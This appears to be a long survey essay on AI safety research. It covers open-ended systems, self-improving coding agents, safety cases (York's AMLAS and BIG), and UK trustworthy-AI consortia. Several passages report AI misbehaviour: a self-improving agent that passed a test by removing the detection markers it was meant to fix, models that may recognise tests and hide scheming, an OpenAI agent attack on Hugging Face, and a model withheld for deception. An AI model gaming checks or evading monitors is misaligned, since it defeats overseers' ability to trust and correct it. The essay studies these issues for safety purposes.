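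Suppose the errors are 0.5 in maze B, 0.1 in maze A and 0 in maze C. The method ranks the mazes by error and, in its simplest setting, gives B, A and C weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, or 55%, 27% and 18% of the practice. These errors go out of date as the agent improves, so the method divides part of the practice, a tenth in this example, in proportion to how long ago the agent last played each maze. If it played B one round ago, A five rounds ago and C four rounds ago, they get 10%, 50% and 40% of that tenth. The chance of playing B next is then 0.9 × 0.545 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 50%, with about 30% for A and 20% for C, which has no exit. Researchers can reduce the wasted practice on C by raising the weights to a higher power, which favours the top-ranked mazes.

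Prediction error is also an imperfect substitute for regret. If a level's reward depends on a coin toss, the agent's predictions there will always be wrong, and the method may keep sending the agent back although there is nothing to learn, as in the noisy television problem.

AdA trained on tasks chosen for how much it could learn from them, but its performance still levelled off. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of its tasks and the size of its neural network. Parker-Holder's work at DeepMind addresses the first limit. He co-led Genie 3, a world model that generates environments an agent can move around in. According to TWIML AI's *Jack Parker-Holder*, this research aims to provide unlimited training environments by learning from internet-scale data. An agent could still learn habits in these environments that work only because the generated world has some incorrect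 physics.

### Human feedback and variety

Before language models, open-ended systems often produced endless new things that nobody cared about. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model trained on human writing has absorbed much of what people find interesting, and can also produce variations on an existing example. It could therefore propose new ideas and help select among them, much as mutation and selection work together in evolution.

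One difficulty comes from DARK's own finding that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) greatly reduced the variety of a model's outputs. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model then trains to produce answers that score well. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024), by Robert Kirk and colleagues, compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good example answers. RLHF generalised better to inputs unlike those in training, and its advantage grew as the inputs became more different.

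The mathematics of the usual training objective suggests why. Developers reward high scores and penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. If *π₀*(*y*) is the original probability of an answer *y*, *r*(*y*) is its score, and *λ* is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

*π₀*(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*λ*).

Suppose two answers start out equally likely and score 1.0 and 0.8. With *λ* = 0.05, the higher-scoring answer becomes exp(4), or about 55, times as likely as the other. The model then gives it 98% of the time, even though people may have preferred it only slightly.

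This does little harm to a customer who wants one good answer, but a search that prompts the same model for a hundred new ideas may get the same few in different words, leaving little to select from. Researchers could generate ideas with a model that hasn't had this training and use a trained one to judge them, or show the model its earlier ideas and ask for something else. The finding doesn't rule out open-ended systems built on language models, but it does make an ordinary chatbot a poor starting point. The chatbot's narrow range hampers discovery, though it also makes its behaviour easier to predict.

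### Does superhuman AI have to be open-ended?

Hughes and colleagues claim that it does. Their argument has roughly four premises:

1. A superhuman AI can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks at a level that no human can match.
2. Those tasks include discovery, since people build up knowledge and technology through open-ended invention.
3. Training on ever larger fixed datasets will not produce such discoveries. A system has to create its own explanations, test them against evidence, and choose what to learn from next.
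4. A system that keeps doing this will keep producing results that people could not have predicted but can learn from.

"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" argues that any superhuman AI must be open-ended. It adds that the foundation models of 2024, large models trained on broad collections of data, were not yet open-ended, and that AlphaGo was open-ended only within the game of Go.

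The first three premises are fairly plausible, though the third is partly a forecast about how far existing training methods can go. The fourth does not follow from them. An AI system that found cures for fifty diseases and then stopped making discoveries would still be better at medical research than any human. Superhuman ability also does not require that people learn anything from the results. A system might design drugs that work for reasons nobody can follow, and it would then fail the learnability condition for a human observer.

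Hughes and colleagues could reply that they care about superhuman AI that is useful and safe, which they say requires people to be able to understand the knowledge it produces. That is a good reason to want learnability, but it turns a claim about what superhuman AI must be into a claim about what it should be. The remaining claim is narrower than the paper's title. An AI system that keeps extending knowledge indefinitely has to be open-ended for some observer, and people have good reason to insist that the observer be human.

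### Does open-endedness make AI hazardous?

In *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025), Sheth, Wehner and colleagues at Microsoft and CISPA, a German research centre for information security, used the definition to warn about open-ended AI. They accept that it could be valuable and do not ask anyone to stop building it, but argue that three of its features make it unusually hard to keep safe.

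An open-ended AI system is unpredictable by definition. The novelty condition implies that whenever people assess the system, some later output will be harder to predict than the ones they have considered. A system that makes scientific discoveries might make a dangerous one. Engineers often define safety as the absence of specified errors, but Sheth and colleagues argue that nobody can specify the errors of a system whose outputs are new.

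Open-ended systems are also difficult to control. Designers give such a system no precise goal so that it can find solutions they wouldn't have thought to ask for. This gives them less say over how it develops, and the limits they set at the start may no longer fit once the system and its surroundings have changed.

An open-ended system's goals may also shift, so a test of whether it pursues what its designers intend may not hold for later versions. Several agents can cause a similar problem together, as in the Edinburgh pricing game. Even if none of them has a goal of causing harm, their incentives may lead them all to cause it.

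The argument from unpredictability is the weakest of the three. People can predict a property of an output without predicting the output itself. Hardly anyone could have foreseen AlphaGo's best moves, but everyone knew they would be legal. Engineers don't need to predict the next bridge design if a program rejects every design that cannot carry the required load. This reply works only where somebody can write the check. Medical advice and new theories lack the specification needed to do so, the same problem that limits verification at Imperial.

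The learnability condition gives a further reply, since watching the system makes it easier to predict. With the error *T* − *t* from the earlier table, an observer who studies each output before the next one appears always has an error of 1. But the two conditions don't guarantee that people can keep up in this way. If the error were 2*T* − *t*, the system would still be novel and learnable, yet the error on the next output would be *t* + 2, which grows without limit. Whether open-ended AI can be supervised depends heavily on this next-step error, which the definition doesn't restrict.

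Studying every output also takes time. Sheth and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which a system can have any two but not all three. They suggest putting safety first in drug discovery and accepting more risk in games and art. BOLD covers both ends of this range. Its planned applications include healthcare, and a games company, Iconic, funds some of its PhD students.

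Some open-ended systems have no clear goal. Others have explicit rewards, including AlphaGo, which was trained to win, and agents that learn from a regret-based curriculum. Their designers face the more familiar risk that the reward leaves out something important.

Hughes and colleagues also see open-endedness as part of the remedy. They compare it to the way societies develop new norms to govern increasingly capable people, and argue that humanity will need to keep finding new ways to manage the risks of superhuman AI. Researchers already use open-ended search to find weaknesses in language models so that developers can make them more robust. This helps only if people understand and fix the weaknesses faster than new ones appear.

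### Self-improving systems in 2025 and 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues presented in 2025, gives some evidence on both arguments. It is a coding agent that edits its own program. At each step, the system picks an agent from an archive, lets it rewrite part of its code, tests the new version on programming problems, and keeps it if it still works. During the experiment, its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, rose from 20% to 50%. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the improvement came from the surrounding code.

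The system improved itself only within narrow limits. People had chosen the problems, and its score could not rise above 100%, although its code could keep changing. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to fix a common fault in which agents falsely report having run a tool. One version achieved a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect the fault.

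That result supports Sheth and colleagues' point about control, because the system changed the mechanism meant to constrain it. It gives less support to their claim about missing goals, since the system had an explicit score and exploited it. They also warn that the history of an open-ended system is hard to trace, but in this case it was fairly easy because the archive preserved each version and the researchers could find the change that had removed the markers.

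Clune is now another co-founder of Recursive, and four of its employees worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, according to *Recursive Superintelligence* by GV, one of the company's main investors. Recursive plans to remove some of the limits that applied in 2025. GV expects Recursive's system to identify its own weaknesses, write its own benchmarks and rewrite its own code, and says it will do so safely. The company wants the system to improve itself without any human involvement. In April 2026 the idea was still at the research stage and untested over long periods, according to The Decoder's *Self-improving AI startup Recursive Superintelligence pulls in $500 million just four months*, which cited a Financial Times report.

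A system that writes its own benchmarks would be harder to assess than the Darwin Gödel Machine. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to choose the measure of error without knowing the system, so that nobody can shape the measure to get the desired result. A rising score on tests the system wrote would be weak evidence of progress and weaker evidence of safety. Outsiders would need tests that the system had neither written nor seen.

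Rocktäschel's stated aim for the company is also hard to reconcile with his earlier paper. He borrows the novelist Stanisław Lem's idea of an "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to absorb, and wants to break through it by automating science. If that means producing discoveries faster than anyone can understand them, the system would no longer be open-ended for human observers under the definition he helped write. According to the same paper, human observers must come first for safety. On a more favourable reading, the system would also condense its findings into theories that people can learn, as scientists have always done. Recursive would then have to train the system to explain clearly as well as to discover, and a benchmark that measures only the system's own performance would not reward clear explanation.

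## Safety cases at York

Anyone who wants to run a nuclear reactor in Britain has to persuade a regulator with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York, says the nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. The practice later spread to offshore oil and gas, railways, aviation and healthcare. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator has to show how its design meets it. This suits new technology, for which nobody has yet written detailed rules.

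A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. For the hospital assistant, one claim is that no patient with dangerously low oxygen will wait behind someone with no danger signs. The evidence might be the proof about the reordering program, but that proof holds only if the sensor readings are correct and up to date. The argument therefore also needs claims that readings arrive within a minute and that an alarm sounds when a sensor comes loose, each with its own evidence. The case also states its context, such as a department where every patient has a sensor and a nurse can override the list.

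York researchers developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s to draw these arguments as diagrams. The main claim is at the top, and lines run down through the reasoning to the evidence, with assumptions and context in boxes at the side. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

### AMLAS and the pedestrian detector

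Engineers cannot trace each safety requirement to specific code in a neural network, as they can in conventional software, because the network learns its behaviour from data. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method for building a safety case for such a component. Each stage produces part of the argument, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage if they find a problem. One of the paper's examples is a camera system that detects pedestrians for a self-driving car.

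The first stage, scoping, connects the network to a danger posed by the whole car, in this case hitting someone at a crossing. The detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. At 30 miles per hour, the car would reach the crossing in less than four seconds. Engineers also record what else might prevent a collision, such as a separate radar that can trigger the brakes, which would make safety less dependent on the network.

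In the second stage, engineers turn this into measurable requirements. The detector must place a pedestrian within 5 pixels of the true position, and its box around the person must be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. It must identify people who are present with an accuracy of at least 0.93, in any pose and across a stated range of lighting. This last requirement makes sense only if "accuracy" means the share of people present whom the detector finds, with a separate limit on false alarms. If it meant the share of all images judged correctly, and 95% of the images showed an empty crossing, a detector that never reported anyone would score 0.95 and pass.

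The third stage is data management. Before collecting any images, developers specify how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be. The images should be taken from the height of the car's camera and cover sunlight, cloud, headlights and street lighting. Completeness is difficult to achieve. For a system that reads 43 kinds of road sign, Hawkins and colleagues count seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. Some of the most important scenes, such as a child running in front of a fast car, can't be photographed safely. Developers can simulate them, but must justify the differences between the simulator and the road.

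Developers train the network on one set of data and check it on a second. A third set, the verification data, is hidden from them and focuses on difficult conditions, such as fog, rain and ice together. If developers could see these images, they might correct the network's mistakes on them without fixing the underlying weakness.

In the fourth stage, learning, developers train several candidate networks, choose one and record their reasons. If the candidates do badly in bright sunlight, the developers may need to go back and collect more sunny images.

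The fifth stage is verification by people independent of the developers. Suppose the hidden data contains 1,000 scenes with a person at the crossing, and the detector finds the person in 940 of them, or 94%. This is weak evidence that it meets the requirement, because a detector with a true rate just under 93% would do at least this well about 12% of the time. If it finds 945, that chance drops to about 3%. The testers also need separate results for each kind of lighting and pose, since a detector with a good average could still miss half the people in dark coats at dusk. Mathematical proofs can add to the evidence, but Hawkins and colleagues warn that proving robustness to tiny changes in pixels does little to show how the network performs in rain.

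In the last stage, deployment, engineers install the network and test the whole car in simulation and on test tracks. The car monitors the light and returns control to a human driver if it gets too dark. It can also compensate for some of the network's mistakes. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car whose detector is right in 80% of frames and which uses the majority result from several frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But consecutive frames show the same person in the same coat, so the errors are unlikely to be independent, and using the majority may help much less.

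Researchers outside York have used AMLAS for a similar system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for the pedestrian detector in an automatic emergency brake, and notes that AMLAS requires 34 pieces of evidence. This is a lot of work for a component with one narrow job. AMLAS also mainly covers networks that learn from labelled examples before use, and it assumes that other engineers have correctly identified the dangers of the whole system.

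### The Centre for Assuring Autonomy and the BIG argument

AMLAS came out of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, for which the University of York announced £12 million. Its successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, is a £10 million partnership between York and Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that owns a ship-inspection company. John McDermid, a professor of software safety at York, led the programme and now directs the centre. The foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* lists a single grant of £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028, so the £12 million and £10 million figures probably include money from other sources.

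The centre tests its methods with outside partners. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review* counts 26 such projects since 2018, in fields including shipping, space and healthcare. The ship-certification company DNV works with the centre on autonomous ships, and the project also supports two PhD students at SAINTS, York's doctoral centre for safe AI, according to DNV's *New partnership significant step towards safety assurance in Maritime Autonomy*. York also has a purpose-built Institute for Safe Autonomy, where researchers have studied how robots might help with triage in emergency departments, according to the BBC's *University of York*.

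In 2025 the centre extended its approach to general-purpose models. AMLAS alone cannot cover these models, because its requirements come from a component's task, and a chatbot has no single task. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the whole system, including the people who use it and those it affects. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". A balanced case covers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects the social and technical arguments, and a grounded one follows established safety practice, with effort in proportion to the risk.

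BIG combines AMLAS with two other York methods, PRAISE for ethics and SACE for autonomous systems in complex environments, according to the Lloyd's Register Foundation. For the hospital assistant, developers might use PRAISE to examine whether patients who speak little English bear more of the risk, while SACE would cover the night shift. AMLAS could handle a narrow component, such as a network that reads heart traces. The language model needs a further argument about dangerous behaviour that might emerge from its general abilities. BIG includes a place for that argument, but developers still need other methods to find out whether a model is deceptive.

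The University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy announces world-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* (2025) presents the BIG argument as a world first. BIG may be the first to combine its particular elements, but researchers elsewhere had published a framework for advanced AI a year earlier.

### How safety cases reached frontier AI

Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed that framework in *Safety Cases* (2024). They listed 16 arguments that the developer of an advanced model might use, and rated each on its practicality, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would still work for very powerful systems. Arguments based on monitoring the model and reading its written reasoning were among the best, but no argument got full marks on all three. Later that year, Marie Buhl and colleagues argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that developers should be able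 to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

AISI also made safety cases a research priority in 2024. Its researchers helped write *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), a template for arguing that a model is incapable of serious cyber-attacks. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) deals with an AI system that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research. The argument has four steps: the system has become good at debate, a system that is good at debate is mostly honest, it will stay honest in use, and its setting can tolerate occasional errors. The second step is especially uncertain because debaters in later experiments sometimes won by exploiting the judge.

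York contributed to this early work mostly indirectly, by supplying some of the engineering background. Clymer and colleagues justified safety cases for AI partly by their use in six British industries, citing a 2016 review that Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly of York co-wrote. Other groups worked out how a developer might argue about deception or dangerous capabilities.

Feakins and colleagues think that those groups left out too much of the original method. Their main criticism is that most safety cases for frontier AI concern a finished model and infer that it is safe to release because tests found no dangerous behaviour. Aircraft engineers argue that a plane is safe by citing their decisions throughout its design as well as its test results. The case for an AI model should likewise cover choices made before training, such as how to limit its knowledge of weapons, and continue until the developer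 withdraws the model. Feakins and colleagues also found a gap in the cyber template, which goes from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyber-attack without arguing that the evidence is enough.

These criticisms are persuasive, but York's alternative is still at an early stage. Feakins and colleagues drew a sample GSN argument about the dangers of weapons and of models that only pretend to be aligned. It shows where evidence would go during development, deployment and later use, but it relies on published techniques and is not a tested case for a real model.

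OpenAI has since moved in the direction York recommended. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because unexpected behaviour at each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. The most likely cause was the July attack by OpenAI's own agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, since OpenAI dates its stronger safeguards from that incident.

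### Reasons to distrust a safety case

The people who write a safety case often want to use the system, so they may look for reasons to approve it. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. Engineers call this "paper safety". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worries that writing safety cases would distort researchers' judgement, and would prefer them to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks throughout development, but this answers his worry only if the project can still be stopped because of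 that evidence.

One remedy is to have someone argue against the safety case. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a different team member writes a "dissent report" that looks for flaws in the case, and the training team must respond. Several senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can stop the run, according to Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Auditors must also have enough access to check the claims. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure the proposals would be enough but thought fully implementing them would be a great improvement. Their main weakness is that the leaders with a veto all work for OpenAI. Outside review is better but can also fail, as it did with the Nimrod, whose safety case had an independent adviser.

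Clymer and colleagues suggested reviewing a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence rejected them. But neither objection shows that the two would work badly together, and OpenAI's dissent report has much the same purpose as a risk case.

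Rare failures are a harder problem. By the rule of thumb used for the hospital, showing that a model causes a serious accident in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks would take about 300,000 representative tasks without an accident. A developer could make this easier to test by dividing the claim. If the model attempts nothing dangerous in 3,000 tasks, and a monitor catches all 300 dangerous actions staged by testers, the upper limits are about 1 in 1,000 for an attempt and 1 in 100 for a miss, which multiply to 1 in 100,000. But this assumes that the monitor catches the model's real attempts as reliably as the staged ones, which would not hold for a model that acts only when it expects to escape notice.

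British safety regulation requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so an operator can stop reducing a risk when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues observe that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite, and suggest that this principle helps. The principle is not enough on its own, because no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite loss, even an unlikely one, and the developer could never stop reducing the risk. Someone first has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and frontier AI lacks the established standards that guide this decision in other industries.

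Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Under AMLAS, developers do not see the verification data. This works for a pedestrian detector because it cannot distinguish a test from real driving, but a language model may be able to. Feakins and colleagues cite an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reduced the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The experimenters could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models detecting the tests.

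Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, safe models always pass the tests, and half of dangerous models pass because they recognise the tests. A pass then lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only to about 5%, and repeating the same kind of test would not lower it further. A failure is much more informative. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests found more deception than in its predecessor.

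A developer can argue that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm, as in the cyber template, and so avoid relying on its good behaviour. This argument gets harder to make as models improve, and it fails if the model hides its abilities. York's answer is to keep collecting evidence after release, when the model is doing real work. OpenAI now monitors all its internal deployments that use tools. Monitoring can reveal behaviour that the tests missed, but perhaps only after harm has begun. That may be acceptable for reversible mistakes, but monitoring is a poor basis for approving a system whose first serious failure could be catastrophic.

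## National consortia on trustworthy and responsible AI

Two national programmes with headquarters at the University of Southampton have worked on both satisfying regulators that a system is safe and making the public willing to use it, since the first does not guarantee the second. Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) ran from 2020 to 2024 with £33 million in funding. Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) began in 2023 and has £35 million. TAS dealt mostly with drones, cars and robots, though its definition of an autonomous system also included software that makes decisions with little or no human control. RAi UK covers AI more generally, including language models.

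### Being trusted and deserving trust

Trust is people's attitude towards a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system itself. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that draws on TAS and similar European programmes, uses the definition of trustworthiness from ISO, the international standards body, under which a trustworthy system meets its stakeholders' expectations in a demonstrable, verifiable and measurable way. Trust is partly emotional and much harder to measure. Researchers can ask people about it or measure things that tend to correlate with it, such as complaints or usage.

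When UKRI announced RAi UK's funding, The Herald quoted a speaker who said that AI can pass thorough technical tests and still not win people's trust, perhaps because it uses their personal data in ways they would not want. By ISO's definition their distrust is justified, because the system does not meet their expectations. It is also easy to trust a language model too much when it writes convincing falsehoods. RAi UK therefore recommends calibrated trust, which means relying on a system where that is warranted and staying sceptical elsewhere.

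An average can hide bad calibration. Imagine the hospital assistant ranks 95% of adults correctly but only 70% of children, and a fifth of the patients are children. Overall, it is right 90% of the time. A nurse who expects 90% accuracy for every patient will trust it far too much with children, even though 90% is the correct average.

TAS aimed for systems that were "both trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice", according to the TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024). A friendly voice or a good advertising campaign can raise trust without making a system any safer, so researchers who measured success by public acceptance alone could count a bad system as a success.

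### The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme

UKRI funded the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme from its Strategic Priorities Fund, and EPSRC managed it. The University of Southampton ran the central hub with King's College London and the University of Nottingham, and UKRI set aside £12 million for it, according to the university's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020). King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* gives the hub's dates as 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2024.

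Six research nodes worked alongside the hub. UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* lists their leaders and host universities, and the last column of the table gives each node's subject as a question.

| Node | Host | Leader at launch | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Bristol | Shane Windsor | How can people rely on a system whose functions evolve? |
| Governance and regulation | Edinburgh | Subramanian Ramamoorthy | Who should approve such systems, and under what rules? |
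| Resilience | York | Radu Calinescu | Does the system cope when something unexpected happens? |
| Trust | Heriot-Watt | Helen Hastie | What makes people trust a machine, or stop trusting it? |
| Verifiability | Leicester | Mohammad Reza Mousavi | Can anyone show that the system meets its requirements? |
| Security | Lancaster | Neeraj Suri | Can the system keep working safely under attack? |

The Trust node was a £3 million project that combined robotics, cognitive science and psychology, with partners at Imperial and Manchester, according to National Technology News' *Universities get £3m to bring trust to autonomous systems*. If the other five nodes cost the same, the six cost £18 million in total.

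That would leave £3 million, the amount UKRI (2021) offered in a later call for up to four projects on responsibility. The call asked for teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars. Ibrahim Habli of York, who also works on safety cases, led one of the projects. According to the University of York, his team set out to trace responsibility through the decisions that led to an accident, to learn from it rather than assign blame. Shannon Vallor led another project at Edinburgh.

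### What the security node found

The final report of the Security node, which Lancaster ran with Cranfield University, describes work on attacks, defences and the people who use autonomous systems (TAS-S, 2024).

An airport that detects an unknown drone needs to know whether it is lost, filming or about to attack. In one TAS-S project, Weisi Guo's team at Cranfield combined machine learning with the physics of drone control to infer a drone's probable purpose from its flight path. TAS-S reports a 48.28% improvement in performance over traditional methods. If this is a relative gain in accuracy, it could mean a rise from 60% to 89%, or from 30% to 44%. An airport therefore can't work out from this figure how often the system would mistake a hobbyist for an attacker.

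The node's researchers also attacked and tried to repair a method of encryption in which two wireless devices derive a secret key from the radio channel between them. Both devices measure the same pattern of echoes, while an eavesdropper elsewhere measures a different one. The researchers showed that an attacker could use a reflecting surface to manipulate the channel and obtain a key that often matched the real one. Most existing defences did not stop this. They then designed two new ways to generate keys, one with neural networks and one with formulas. In simulation, these resisted an attacker who placed a reflecting surface between the devices, even when the attacker knew how the devices processed their measurements. Simulation alone cannot show how well they would work in a street full of moving traffic.

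The third result is about electronic stability control in ordinary cars, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid. Anders af Wåhlberg and Lisa Dorn of Cranfield examined what share of crashes it prevents, and estimates ranged from 38% to 77%, depending on the method. They also found that crashes were already falling before the technology arrived, and that the trend was weaker afterwards. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore credit stability control with some of a fall that had already begun. If estimates vary this much for a single device with one job, early claims about the safety of driverless cars deserve a lot of caution.

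The node's work on drivers also found that people who trusted regulators and manufacturers more tended to trust automated systems more. *Trust Me?* (McGarry, 2021), a report on a workshop with experts from industry and universities, concludes that trust is a "distributed concern" made up of many relationships, which fits this finding. But the correlation doesn't show that a better regulator would make people trust automated systems more, since some people may be more trusting of everything.

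By October 2024 the node had 62 publications, with 219 citations in total and at most 21 for any single publication. Many were recent, so low citation counts are unsurprising. A member of the node contributed to ISO 39003, a standard on ethics for automated vehicles. The node's research also led to Mindgard, an AI security company.

The programme's directors claimed more than this. At the 2024 showcase, Michael Boniface of Southampton said that TAS had shown how autonomous systems can improve lives, make society more inclusive and help the economy. Gopal Ramchurn, who directed the hub, more modestly called the exhibits "early results". *Thanks and goodbye*, the closing post of the TAS Functionality Node at Bristol, devotes much of its space to public engagement, including a competition for schoolchildren to design a robot. An evaluation of the Strategic Priorities Fund, published by UKRI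 (2026), found that the fund increased the amount of high-quality research across disciplines. This finding applies to the fund as a whole and doesn't show that any autonomous system became safer because of TAS.

### Responsible AI UK and its keystone projects

RAi UK overlapped with the last year of TAS and kept some of the same people. UKRI awarded it £31 million in June 2023 (Times Higher Education, *Southampton to lead £31 million ethical AI research project*, 2023) and later added £4 million. The programme gives its start date as May 2023 and was due to run for four years. Ramchurn is its chief executive, and Gina Neff, who studies the social effects of technology, is his deputy (RAi UK, *RAi Annual Report 2023-24*, 2024). RAi UK is separate from BRAID, the responsible AI programme at Edinburgh.

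The largest grants, about £3.5 million each, went to three "keystone" projects, according to UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*. Marion Oswald of Northumbria University leads one of them, PROBabLE Futures, which studies AI that gives police and courts probabilities. She worries most about tools that take information from one part of the justice system and affect someone's life in another, where people may not know how uncertain the output was.

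This could happen with face recognition. A camera scans 10,000 people, five of whom are wanted by the police. The system correctly flags four of the five and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others, or about ten people. Only about 4 in 14 alerts, or 29%, are therefore correct. The officer at the scene may know this and check the person's identity. But if the file records only that the system "matched" the suspect, a prosecutor or jury who reads it months later may think the match is almost certainly correct.

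By late 2025 the project had produced a checklist for police forces, policy briefs on earlier technologies and what RAi UK (2025) calls the first international collection of mock-trial studies on uncertain AI evidence. Oswald also privately briefed a House of Lords committee. RAi UK describes the project's influence on policy as "exceptional" and says that its evidence can prevent miscarriages of justice. The team has reached the relevant bodies, including the Ministry of Justice and the College of Policing, but this doesn't show whether officers write better case files as a result. The obvious next test would be to compare files from forces that use the checklist with files from forces that don't.

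At Queen Mary University of London, Maria Liakata leads AdSoLve, a project on the limits of language models in medicine and law. She pointed out that British judges may already use these models to summarise cases, and that medical question-answering services are reaching the public. Average accuracy is a poor guide in both settings, because a summary can get 49 sentences out of 50 right but leave out the one an appeal depends on, and a patient cannot easily tell which part of a fluent answer is false.

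Simone Stumpf's project at the University of Glasgow, Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM), aims to let people without a background in AI audit the systems that affect them. It plans to give them software tools for finding bias and invented facts. For example, a triage nurse might notice that a hospital's AI assistant gives low priority to patients who play down their pain. She could then change only the wording of some notes and see whether the patients' priority changed. An outside engineer might never think to try this. But the nurse would be unlikely to notice an error that affects one patient in 5,000, so this kind of audit can supplement statistical testing but not replace it.

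UKRI's announcement describes what the Queen Mary and Glasgow projects intended to do. It is evidence that the projects chose sensible problems, but it cannot show how well Stumpf's tools work or what Liakata's team has learned.

RAi UK's four-year term began in May 2023 and runs to spring 2027. Its keystone projects could run longer, because UKRI's *Responsible AI UK keystone projects* allowed up to 48 months from a start no later than 1 May 2024. It is unclear what will follow. UKRI's February 2026 AI strategy includes responsible and trustworthy AI among its six priorities, but techUK's *First-ever AI Strategy for UKRI marks bold plan to make AI deliver* mentions no successor to the consortium. Other funders have not replaced much of the money so far. RAi UK estimated that its work had attracted at least £3 million in further funding, but its August 2025 table of results records £1.9 million.

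### How a consortium spends its money

UKRI chose the six TAS nodes and gave them their own leaders and subjects. The hub coordinated them, represented the programme to outsiders and supported smaller projects. One of these projects studied how Kaspar, a robot that works with autistic children, could explain causes to the children. In another TAS project, York, Southampton and an NHS trust built a prototype for robot-assisted triage in emergency departments.

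RAi UK also awards grants itself, so its leaders act as a small research funder. This lets them respond faster than a research council could and set up projects between universities that would not have applied together. It also gives a few academics considerable power over which questions their colleagues can get funding to study. Besides its keystone projects, RAi UK funds partnerships abroad, work that puts existing research into practice, and short projects led by postdoctoral researchers.

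By November 2025 RAi UK had put over £17 million into projects, and its 2025 report lists 28 of them. If the £17 million includes the £10.5 million for the three keystone projects, the other 25 received about £260,000 each on average. One of these, a Nottingham project on how artists see AI, collected 36 survey responses before commissioning artworks for an exhibition. That sample may be enough to give artists ideas, but it is far too small to show what the creative industries think.

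The same report counts 157 publications, 36 cases of influence on policy, 14 artistic and technical products and 432 "engagement activities", almost three times the number of publications. Some of these activities have clear value. In September 2025, RAi UK and two other UKRI hubs brought 340 researchers from 59 institutions to Northumbria for the first UK AI Research Symposium. Ramchurn also served as a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, concentrating on sustainability. But the number of events and conversations does not show whether they changed any decisions.

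### Too thin and too late?

These programmes arguably spread their money too thinly, because a large team with its own computing can attempt experiments that 25 small projects cannot. The TAS showcase had stands on forest pests, smart farming, robot translators, folk music and grippers that can pick up paper cranes. By contrast, in 2026 the government offered up to £40 million over six years for a single AI laboratory, according to Computer Weekly's *UK lab gets funding to drive foundational AI research*. That is more than RAi UK's whole budget.

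The consortia were also slow to take up the most capable general-purpose models. This is a weak criticism of TAS, which UKRI designed before hospitals or courts had reason to consider using chatbots. It applies better to RAi UK, which started six months after ChatGPT's release and began its main projects on language models a year after that. Lack of money to train such models is only a partial excuse, because researchers could use commercial ones. Akbir Khan's debate experiment at UCL, for example, used a leading commercial model.

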